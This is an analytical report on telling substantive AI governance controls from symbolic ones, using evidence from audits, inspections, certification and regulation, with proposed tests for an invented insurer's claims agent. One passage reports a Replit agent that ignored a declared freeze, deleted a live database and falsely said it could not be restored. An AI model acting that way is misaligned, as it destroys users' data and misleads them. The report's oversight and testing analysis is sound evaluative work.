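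Little of the research in Deng and colleagues' review also involved watching people work. Interviews were the main method, used in 106 studies, while 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops. Only three reported contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two used controlled experiments. People who agree to an interview about responsible AI probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. They may describe the official procedure accurately without knowing how many colleagues follow it. So the evidence that companies have created procedures is much stronger than the evidence that most staff use them.

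### Denials in 1.2 seconds

Investigations of individual companies can show how a written control worked in practice. Claim reviews at the American health insurer Cigna resembled the invented insurer's 20-second review. In March 2023, ProPublica reported on a Cigna program called PxDx, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. The program flagged mismatches, and Cigna's doctors signed off on the denials in batches.

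Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's doctors signed its denials, but internal records that ProPublica obtained showed that they had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The reviews took about 100 hours in total, compared with the 50,000 hours they would have taken at ten minutes per claim.

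Nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so this was closer to no review than to a poor one. The signatures would have looked the same either way. Only the time spent on each claim revealed the practice. The public learned of it from leaked records and former employees.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that the program used simple sorting technology to check claims for common, low-cost procedures, and that the reviews took place after patients had received their care. Many of the denials may well have been correct, since the speed of the reviews doesn't show how many were wrong. PxDx was also much simpler than a modern AI agent. But the reviews became cursory because a few doctors had a large number of cases, and that pressure would be at least as strong with a system that can handle more kinds of claims.

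### A freeze that existed only in the prompt

A written rule can also fail because the people responsible for it never turn it into a technical limit. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an AI agent from Replit. He declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also wrongly told him that he could not restore the data.

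Lemkin had clearly stated his rule in the prompt more than once, but the agent still had permission to delete the records. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which would replace an instruction with a technical limit.

Lemkin was one entrepreneur trying out a product, so his case doesn't show how often large companies make this mistake. But a company whose policy bans unapproved changes to live data can check its agents' permissions in a few minutes to see whether they can make such changes anyway.

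## Whether outside checks make controls real

A company can check an agent's permissions in a few minutes, but the manager who would have to tighten them may prefer not to look. The company could instead have an outside auditor or certifier check them. Power warned that auditors tend to check paperwork, and Edelman found that judges tended to accept it. But outside checks differ in who chooses the checker and what happens after a bad result, and research on pollution and workplace injuries suggests that both differences matter a lot.

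### A chemical industry programme without inspectors

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of ten principles and six codes of practice that every member had to adopt.

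The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. A member had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose the amount, and using less paper in its offices could count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to verify. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but ten years later it had not expelled any.

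King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using data on the toxic emissions that American plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared 3,606 plants with others of similar size in the same line of business between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, and members improved more slowly than non-members.

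The evidence that members improved more slowly is fragile. The difference lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, and members may have appeared to pollute more partly because they reported emissions more carefully. King and Lenox are more confident that joining did not make companies improve faster.

Economists call it adverse selection when a badge that requires no proof attracts the companies with the most to hide, and moral hazard when members skimp on the work because nobody checks. Suppose a trade association gave a responsible AI badge to any insurer that sent in a signed self-assessment. The invented insurer that had set its software to confirm denials automatically would gain more from the badge than a competitor with a careful review, and customers would then find it harder to tell the two apart.

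Responsible Care may still have done some good. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and companies outside the programme improved faster after it began. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies that had not joined. In a comparison of members with non-members, that benefit would count against the programme.

They also contrast it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear operators inspect one another. The institute has twice shown its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. The political scientist Joseph Rees considers the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. But the institute had few members, and they faced little competition, so its methods might not suit the thousands of companies that use AI.

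Responsible Care later became stricter. By 2002, a new management system had replaced the old codes, and members had to join a security programme with third-party verification, according to the industry's reply in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King cites a federal government report that credits his and Lenox's research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. He argues that effective programmes depend on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and on impartial checks of whether members comply.

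### The same certificate for different work

ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management systems, adds the outside check that Responsible Care at first lacked. A certifier visits the company and decides whether its system meets the standard. But like the chemical industry's codes, the standard sets no limits on emissions. Pacific Institute's *Managing a Better Environment* (2000) concluded from a two-year investigation that certification could offer objective evidence that a company had met its requirements, but that using the standard without transparency and accountability could be counterproductive.

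Companies with the same certificate can comply with its standard to very different degrees. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied ISO-certified firms in China and found that the firms chose how far to comply. Their choice depended on what their customers wanted, whether those customers monitored them, the sanctions expected from customers, and what the firms were able to do.

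The differences matter because a plant's environmental performance depends partly on how well it implements ISO 14001. On average, the certificate may still be a good sign. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in 2005 that certified American plants reduced their pollution more than uncertified ones. A customer who knows only that a supplier is certified can therefore expect somewhat better results than usual, but can't tell whether that supplier performs well.

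The Chinese evidence also suggests that how customers use a certificate can make it more valuable. A software supplier has little reason to do more than pass the certification audit if a hospital just files its AI certificate away, but much more reason if the hospital also asks how often reviewers overruled the system last month and might change suppliers over the answer.

### Which companies keep their promises

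Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when a company's commitment to regulate itself leads to better compliance. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act. Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

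These findings can be reconciled, even though close surveillance is a kind of threat. A company that makes a promise to escape a particular penalty may lose interest once the danger has passed, but general surveillance continues after the promise. A company that knows regulators also watch its competitors has less reason to fear that those competitors will save money by cheating. Short and Toffel attribute the results to the company's own sense of obligation. They argue that the way regulators enforce the law can strengthen or undermine it.

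Facilities with a poor record of compliance were significantly less likely to keep their commitments. Dirtier chemical companies were also more likely to join Responsible Care, so the companies that most need to change may be keen to join voluntary AI schemes but unlikely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### The auditors of Gujarat

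An outside auditor has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays her. Companies will prefer a lenient auditor, so a strict one may lose business. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment to test how much this matters and whether a different arrangement would help.

The Indian state of Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Audit firms could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their licence for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while visiting a typical textile plant three times and testing its air and water would have cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

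The researchers worked with the state regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules:

| | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Researchers assign one at random |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated price | A central fund pays a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning |
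| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, auditors earn 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

The repeated readings, or back-checks, showed that the usual audits were unreliable. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also ordered back-checks at plants under the old rules. About 56% of these readings were within the legal limit, but auditors had reported about 85% as within it. For dust from boiler chimneys, 73% of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks, more than half of which were above it.

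The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants where the new rules applied, so more honest participants can't fully explain the drop. A company that wants a reliable AI audit should therefore pay more attention to the auditor's incentives than to her reputation.

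The audits also reduced pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the plants with the highest readings. In wastewater from plants whose waste received no further treatment, organic pollution averaged 191 milligrams per litre. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would reduce that to about 148, still nearly five times the legal limit of 30.

The dirtiest plants probably improved most because Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. If the regulator had ignored honest reports, the plants would have had little reason to spend money on cleaner equipment.

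The experiment can't show how much each rule contributed, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the rules support one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If auditors weren't assigned at random, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and back-checks would have to outweigh that benefit. And an auditor paid less than the tests cost would have to skip some of them, however she got the job. The researchers also have evidence that paying auditors for accuracy improved reports further in the second year, but that evidence doesn't come from the experiment's randomization.

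An AI audit could copy most of this design. A financial regulator could assign auditors to insurers, pay them from a levy on the industry and have a second auditor repeat a fifth of the work. But Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, and AI audits would be harder to check because they involve more judgment. Two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers, but two experienced claims handlers may honestly disagree about whether a scratched phone was already broken. A back-check would have to allow for such disagreement, which would make a lenient auditor harder to detect.

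### Random safety inspections

Government inspectors avoid part of the auditor's problem because the company neither chooses nor pays them. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 California workplaces that the state had randomly chosen for a safety inspection with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% and injury costs by 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. They found no sign that the inspections reduced jobs or sales.

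The sample was too small to give a precise estimate, and the true reduction in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 18%. The same team later studied a much larger federal programme, which used a lottery to choose which of 13,251 dangerous workplaces to inspect. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* reports that being chosen reduced serious injuries by 3% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. This probably underestimates the effect of an inspection, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were never inspected and about a quarter of the others were inspected later.

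Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, estimate a larger effect, with each inspection reducing serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries, over five years. A federal inspection cost the agency about $3,400, so each injury prevented would have cost about $1,400. They also estimate that the agency could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces more carefully.

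The studies suggest that inspections prevent some injuries, but not most. Someone inspecting AI controls could probably have a similar effect where the controls are easy to test. She could ask the duty manager to halt the agent, try a dummy claim above the payment limit and read the log for last Tuesday. She would find it harder to spot an unfairly denied claim than a safety inspector does to spot a missing saw guard.

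### New York City's law on hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote to have an independent auditor test those tools for race and gender bias every year. They must also publish the results and notify applicants. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio is 0.7. Under a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. Local Law 144 requires employers to report the ratio but sets no minimum. Lawmakers hoped that publicity would let applicants avoid unfair employers and give employers a reason to use fairer tools.

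In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers searched for audits and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

These figures don't show what share of employers disobey the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. The law covers software whose score is the only factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor or can overrule the rest. If an employer gives the score 40% of the weight and each of two interviews 30%, the law covers its software. It probably doesn't cover the same software at an employer that gives the score 30% and each interview 35%, and applicants can't see these weights.

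An employer that publishes nothing may therefore have no such tool, may have decided that its tool falls outside the law, may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and disliked the result. Compliance was 100% if only 18 of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, but 10% if 180 did. *Null Compliance* is named for this situation, in which an employer's silence doesn't show whether it obeyed the law.

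Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad result, since it could help an applicant sue for discrimination. This may explain why nearly all of the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. More audits have appeared since, with at least 116 public by early November 2024, but the larger collection is still skewed if employers withhold the worst results.

Auditors have almost as much freedom as employers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules let them decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers also lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually see the vendor's training data. *Auditing Work*, based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, concludes that the law has not created an effective auditing regime. It found that auditors, vendors and employers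 were deciding for themselves what the law meant in practice, much as Edelman would have expected.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints, but an applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her won't know to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it checked compliance.

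The clearest evidence came from repeating the department's work. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from a seller of compliance documents, the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one. The 17 are not proven, but a difference that large suggests that the department was missing a lot, just as the back-checks exposed the auditors in Gujarat. According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, which are the cases where applicants most need its help.

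DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations, so employers may face stricter checks than in the law's first years. In August 2026, however, City & State (2026) described another critical state audit, of the city's own use of AI. The audit found that the city relied on its agencies to report which AI tools they used. The city replied that its March report had documented a record number of tools. That could mean better reporting or more tools, and only an independent search of the agencies' systems would show which.

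### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate tests

ISO/IEC 42001 applies the approach of ISO 14001 to AI. A certifier first reads the company's policies and risk assessments, then interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow these documents. The certifier returns for a shorter visit each year and repeats the full assessment after three years. A competent certifier could well find that the insurer's staff have never registered an agent or that nobody has read the log since March.

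The company selects its controls from a list in the standard and must justify any it leaves out. It also decides which parts of its business the certificate covers, so the invented insurer could obtain a certificate for its customer-service chatbot and leave out the agent that denies claims. A customer who sees the logo on the insurer's website would have to read the scope statement to learn that the agent isn't covered.

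Even a certificate that covers the claims agent would mostly concern how the insurer manages it. If the insurer measured the agent's rate of wrong denials badly, the certifier might accept a figure that was far too low.

The insurer also chooses and pays its certifier, the same arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues give ISO 14001 certification as another example. National accreditation bodies supervise certifiers, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets out what a certifier of AI management systems must be able to do. But the false reports in Gujarat came from auditors who also needed a licence that they could lose. Accreditation would offer more protection if the accreditor regularly repeated a sample of each certifier's work without warning and published how often the results differed.

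Nobody appears to have published data that link ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to fewer AI incidents. The standard dates from December 2023, so few companies have held a certificate for long. Most also have no duty to disclose their incidents. For now, the best guide is experience with ISO 14001, which suggests a modest average benefit and large differences between certificate holders.

### Insurers and Cyber Essentials

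A company that sells liability insurance has a stronger interest in an honest check than a certifier does, because it pays when a control fails. It could ask for proof of a spending limit before offering cover, or charge less to companies that have one. (The invented insurer would be the customer here, since it would need cover for its own agent's mistakes.)

Some insurers have begun excluding AI from their policies. Verisk, an American firm that drafts standard wording for many insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion. A company without cover has to pay for its own mistakes, so it has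 more reason to prevent them, but it also has no insurer that might check its controls.

Others have started to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched policies through Lloyd's of London for losses that occur when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Someone must assess the tool beforehand to establish what performance to expect. These policies are too new for anyone to know whether customers with particular controls make fewer claims.

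Cyber Essentials, a certificate the British government has backed since 2014, gives some idea of what could develop. It covers five technical controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, a company answers questions about its systems and an assessor reviews the answers. For the higher one, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor tests the systems. The government says organisations with the controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims.

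Part of that difference probably comes from which companies get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect, but careful companies make a claim in 1% of years and careless ones in 15%. If 95% of certified companies are careful and only 20% of the others are, certified companies will make claims in 1.7% of years and the others in 12.2%. Certified companies would then make 86% fewer claims.

The example needs very strong assumptions to come close to 92%, so the controls probably account for part of that figure. They are also specific and well understood. An assessor can check whether a laptop has the latest security update, and everyone agrees that it should. A comparable AI certificate might cover payment limits, separate access to live data and a working stop switch. Human review would be harder to certify.

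Insurance also protects the company that buys it, not necessarily the people its AI system harms. The liability insurer pays nothing when a customer accepts a wrong denial, so it would care more about large, visible failures that lead to lawsuits than about many small injustices.

### The law in December 2026

The EU AI Act will provide the most extensive legal check on deployers, but *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus had postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a deployer that fails to assign competent overseers to a hiring tool does not breach this part of the Act, though laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.

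Many AI agents will remain outside the high-risk rules even after those dates. The Act's list includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, but an agent that settles claims for broken phones probably isn't high-risk. An outside check on the invented insurer's denials would have to come from insurance regulation and consumer law.

In the United States, the best-known new state laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster, the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. A company that only buys an agent has no duties under these laws. It may learn more about its vendor's model from the documents the laws require,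 but an audit of the vendor won't show whether the buyer has set a limit on the agent's payments.

### What the EU delay can test

The postponement removed an approaching deadline without changing what AI systems can do. If companies were building controls mainly to meet the deadline, we would expect them to cut budgets or stop hiring after the postponement. It should make little difference if they were building controls because their agents make costly mistakes.

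It is a less direct test of the fashion view. Abrahamson excludes declines that follow a change in the law, so cuts at companies facing the postponed duties would be evidence of legal pressure. Companies that the duties never covered would provide a better test. If an American retailer with no European business also lost interest in AI controls in the autumn of 2026, it would probably be following other companies rather than the law.

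Nobody seems to have published a survey that follows the same companies from before the delay to after it. EY's September survey can't show whether companies weakened their controls, because a company can cut its controls and keep its policy. Spending on monitoring and the number of people who review AI decisions would be better measures. In the coming months, companies will set many of those budgets for the first time since the amendment. Researchers would also have to start the comparison before July 2026, because the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and some companies may have slowed down as soon as they heard about it.

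Short and Toffel's results suggest it is a good sign if companies keep working on their controls during the delay, when they face no immediate threat of sanctions under the Act. Close surveillance also helped in their study, so European authorities could use the time before December 2027 to train inspectors to read an agent's log.

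## Evidence that tells substantive controls from symbolic ones

An inspector may find a human approval for every denial in an insurer's log, whether the handlers study the photographs or take twenty seconds. To tell the difference, she needs evidence that an insurer with twenty-second reviews could seldom produce.

Even impressive-looking evidence about a control is worth very little if companies with symbolic controls would produce it nearly as often as companies with substantive ones.

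Researchers who investigate single cases distinguish hoop tests from smoking-gun tests. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, an explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, while failing only weakens it. Having a written policy is a hoop test for a substantive programme. If a tester secretly plants a wrong denial and a handler overturns it, that is closer to passing a smoking-gun test.

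### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose 1,000 companies use AI agents. Of these, 250 have substantive controls and 750 have symbolic ones. All 250 companies with substantive controls have a written AI policy, and so do 730 of the others, or 98% in total. (EY found the same share among large American companies, but all the other numbers here are invented.)

Suppose also that 80% of the companies with substantive controls can cite a launch that a review stopped or changed, compared with 20% of the others. Finally, suppose a tester plants one fault in each agent's work, and reviewers catch it at 70% of the companies with substantive controls and 10% of the others.

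| What an observer has learned about a company | Companies with substantive controls that fit | Companies with symbolic controls that fit | Chance that the controls are substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 250 | 750 | 25% |
| It has a policy | 250 | 730 | 25.5% |
| It has a policy, and a review stopped or changed a launch | 200 | 146 | 58% |
| The same, and reviewers caught the planted fault | 140 | About 15 | 91% |
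| The same, but reviewers missed the planted fault | 60 | About 131 | 31% |

The observer learns almost nothing from the policy about whether the controls are substantive. A missed fault doesn't prove that they are symbolic, since good reviewers miss things too, but it offsets most of the evidence from the changed launch that they are substantive.

The results depend heavily on how often symbolic programmes can produce the evidence. If 40% of them could show a changed launch, instead of 20%, finding one would raise the probability that a programme is substantive to 41% rather than 58%.

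In *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing* (2015), Fairfield and Charman recommend measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, the logarithmic scale engineers use for sound. They cite the statistician I. J. Good's view that people can't reliably judge differences in belief smaller than about one decibel. In the example, the policy provides about 0.1 decibels of evidence, the changed launch 6 and the caught fault 8.5. Fairfield and Charman also warn that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves a good deal of arbitrariness, so the example is better for comparing kinds of evidence than for scoring a real company.

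### Why the evidence must be independent

The calculation assumes that each piece of evidence adds new information. Suppose the insurer's annual report describes a launch that its risk committee stopped, and a business magazine then reports the same launch. An observer who counted these as two changed launches would put the probability at 85%. The correct figure is still 58%, because the magazine only repeated the insurer's story.

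A changed launch and a caught fault can also have the same cause. A manager willing to stage a changed launch for visitors may also warn the handlers about a planted fault. If 40% of the symbolic companies that can show a changed launch would also catch the fault, instead of 10%, a caught fault would raise the probability that a company's controls are substantive to 71% instead of 91%.

Fairfield and Charman point out that whether sources are independent depends on which explanation one is considering. If the programme is for show, the same communications department may have briefed both a risk manager and a claims manager, in which case their accounts are not independent. It would be safer for the inspector to get the launch records from the team whose launch changed, and to have the fault planted by someone neither manager knows.

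### From weak evidence to strong

Nobody has measured how often symbolic programmes produce each kind of evidence, so any ranking involves judgement. This one goes from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

| Evidence | How a symbolic programme could produce it |
|---|---|
| A written policy | Someone copies one in an afternoon |
| A committee | Busy executives meet every quarter and approve everything |
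| Training counts | Staff click through a compulsory course |
| A certificate | The company leaves its riskiest agent out of the scope |
| Decisions that a review changed | Staff record trivial edits, or changes they would have made anyway |
| A technical limit in the live system | The limit exists, but managers set it very high or grant many exceptions |
| Results of unannounced tests | Someone warns the staff |

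A committee is weak evidence that a programme is sincere, because a company that wants only approval can set one up just as easily. Committees can still be useful, as diversity committees seemed to be in American workplaces. A certificate is stronger evidence than a training count because a certifier at least samples some records.

Changed decisions are more informative because the company usually gives something up to make them. U.S. prosecutors also look for them. The Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to find out whether a company accused of a crime had only a "paper program". Its questions include whether compliance concerns ever led the company to stop, modify or further examine a deal, and whether the company has refused its compliance staff's requests for resources. Good, Dunn and Wykowska (2024) explain in *Key Updates to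 the DOJs Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* that companies also use the guidance to see how prosecutors might judge them. A company can therefore prepare its examples in advance.

A technical limit is even better evidence, because a company can't put one in the live system without changing what the agent can do. But it is evidence only about that limit, so an insurer whose payment limit works perfectly may still have an ineffective review process.

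Unannounced tests rank highest because they measure results and a company can't easily prepare for them. Airports have used them for years. *Covert Testing*, an archived page from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), describes software that inserts images of threats into X-ray pictures of bags at any time of day. The agency has tens of thousands of these images and regularly adds more. Employees also carry inert bomb parts through checkpoints.

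### Tests for the insurer's claims agent

An inspector could test the insurer's five controls as follows:

| Control | What to ask for | A good answer | A bad answer | How the insurer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory entry | A list of every program that used the payment system last month | Each agent on the list has an entry and an owner who knows about it | The list includes an agent that nobody registered | Staff register everything the day before, under one person's name |
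| Payment limit | The history of changes to the limit and all exceptions to it | There are few exceptions, each with a reason and an end date | The manager produces the policy but no settings | Staff lower the limit for the inspection and raise it afterwards |
| Human review | Wrong denials planted among an ordinary day's cases | Handlers overturn most of them and leave valid denials alone | Handlers confirm nearly all of them | A supervisor warns the handlers |
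| Log | A reconstruction of one decision that a customer disputed | Staff find the documents, the reasons and what the handler saw | The log records an approval and nothing else | Staff have a language model write plausible reasons afterwards |
| Stop switch | A halt at a time the inspector chooses | The manager on duty stops the agent and its queue, and manual work begins | The manager has to ring the vendor | The insurer insists on a date and has an engineer standing by |

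Several of these tricks work only if the insurer knows the inspection date or the sample in advance. The inspector can counter them by choosing both and by comparing the insurer's records with ones it can't easily alter, such as the bank's list of payments.

The human review needs the most care. A reviewer may miss one planted denial by chance, so the inspector should use several. If a good review catches each planted denial 70% of the time and a symbolic one 10% of the time, then with ten planted denials the good review would catch at least five about 95% of the time, and the symbolic one about 0.2% of the time. Scoring individual handlers would take many more planted denials. At one European airport, researchers needed about 100 planted images per screener to get a reasonably reliable score.

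The planted cases should resemble ordinary work and turn up at the usual rate, because reviewers may look harder when they expect errors. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked drafts that might contain a wrong financial figure. It checked more when the researchers truthfully told it that errors were more common. It caught a third of the errors when limited to one lookup and all of them with nine. People may behave differently, but if reviewers check more during a test week, the test will overstate how well ordinary review works.

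The inspector should also count only the denials that handlers overturn, because people may notice a problem and do nothing about it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested this with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts disagreed with 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised their own ratings only slightly more often after a planted error (21%) than after a correct rating (17%).

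Some of the planted faults should be in the agent's steps, not just its final letter. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch an agent's errors by checking its output alone. For example, the insurer's agent might write a denial that looks reasonable after reading the wrong customer's policy. The test should also include valid denials, since a handler could catch every planted fault by overturning every denial. The insurer must use fictional customers or intercept the letters so that nobody receives a wrong denial because of the test.

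The inspector can also time the response. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI developers measure the share of planted flaws that get past both automated monitors and human reviewers. It also divides response time into three parts: from the agent's action to an automated warning, from the warning to a human review, and from the review to a remedy. If the insurer's agent makes a faulty payment at 9:00, the monitor flags it at 9:05, a person reads the warning at 15:00 and the agent stops at 15:10, the insurer needs someone to read the warnings sooner, and a faster stop switch would hardly help.

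### What a lawsuit can reveal

Outsiders normally can't run such tests, but a court can sometimes order a company to hand over its records. In 2023 the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued the American health insurer UnitedHealth over its use of a model called nH Predict. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), they allege that the insurer used the model to override doctors and deny care to elderly patients, knowing it was wrong 90% of the time. They have not proved this, but in February 2025 the court let their claims for breach of contract proceed.

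The contract claims matter here because, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the insurer's plan documents specifically promised that clinicians would make coverage decisions, and the plaintiffs say the use of nH Predict was inconsistent with this. The court therefore allowed them to seek evidence on whether the insurer had kept that promise.

The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs asked for seven categories of documents, including the insurer's policies for care after a hospital stay and records of how it developed and used nH Predict. It suggests that customers in other insurance disputes should routinely ask for AI chat files, AI policies and documents about oversight. For the invented insurer, the documents about oversight would be the most useful. They could show how long each handler looked at a denial, and if that was only twenty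 seconds, the insurer would be unlikely to volunteer the information.

Records of appeals would be less useful for estimating the error rate. Customers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of appeals that succeed could be much higher than the share of all denials that are wrong. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI can reinforce historically unjust patterns of denial. An average error rate could hide these patterns, so an inspector should compare denials across groups of customers too.

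### Judging an ethics office

In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025) call an ethics office symbolic if it advertises itself as promoting ethical values but doesn't promote them. They write mainly about AI developers, although they think most of their argument applies to other organisations. In a company that buys its AI, the nearest equivalent to an ethics office is a responsible AI team or committee.

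They argue that an ethics office is more than symbolic if and only if it has power. They take their account of power from a 1971 theory by the organisational researcher David Hickson and his colleagues. In that theory, an office has power if it copes with uncertainty that affects the rest of the organisation, if others can't easily replace it, and if its work is so central that closing it would quickly disrupt the organisation.

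Biddle and colleagues use Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council as their example of an office without power. Google announced the council in March 2019 to consider difficult questions such as facial recognition. The members were unpaid outsiders who would meet four times a year and give advice that Google's developers could ignore. Google dissolved the council nine days later, after criticism of its membership. Biddle and colleagues argue that closing it would have caused little disruption even if it had operated for longer.

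They suggest three groups of questions that an auditor or journalist could ask:

- To find out whether the office is genuine, they ask what values it promotes, whether it gives other teams specific requirements, and whether staff can report problems confidentially.
- To find out whether it has power, they ask whether projects need its approval, whether it ever refuses, and whether other teams follow its rules.
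- To find out whether it can do its job, they ask about its budget, staff and access to information, and about who monitors the office itself.

The last group is meant to detect offices that have power but still fall short. Such an office may have too few people to cover a large company, may waive its principles when a deadline is close, or may help hide misconduct.

Some of these questions expose a symbolic programme much better than others. Any company can hire someone to write thoughtful principles that suit its business. A large budget is harder to fake, but it could pay for conferences and brochures. A record of refused projects is the best evidence on the list, particularly if the investigator can confirm a refusal with the team that wanted the project. Questions about power may also expose many weak offices. Deng and colleagues found that boards for reviewing algorithms were still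 rare and often lacked clear authority or resources.

Requiring an office to be central could give the wrong answer, however. If the insurer's responsible AI team built the payment limit and a good review screen into the claims software, those controls would keep working without the team, and the insurer could close it without disruption for months. The team would look symbolic by this test, even though it had done more than most.

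Giving an office power also doesn't guarantee less harm, as the experience of banks that appointed chief risk officers suggests. Biddle and colleagues' questions are therefore better for detecting policy–practice decoupling, where a company doesn't follow its policy, than means–ends decoupling, where it follows the policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. An investigator would still have to plant some faults to find out whether a powerful office had chosen controls that work.

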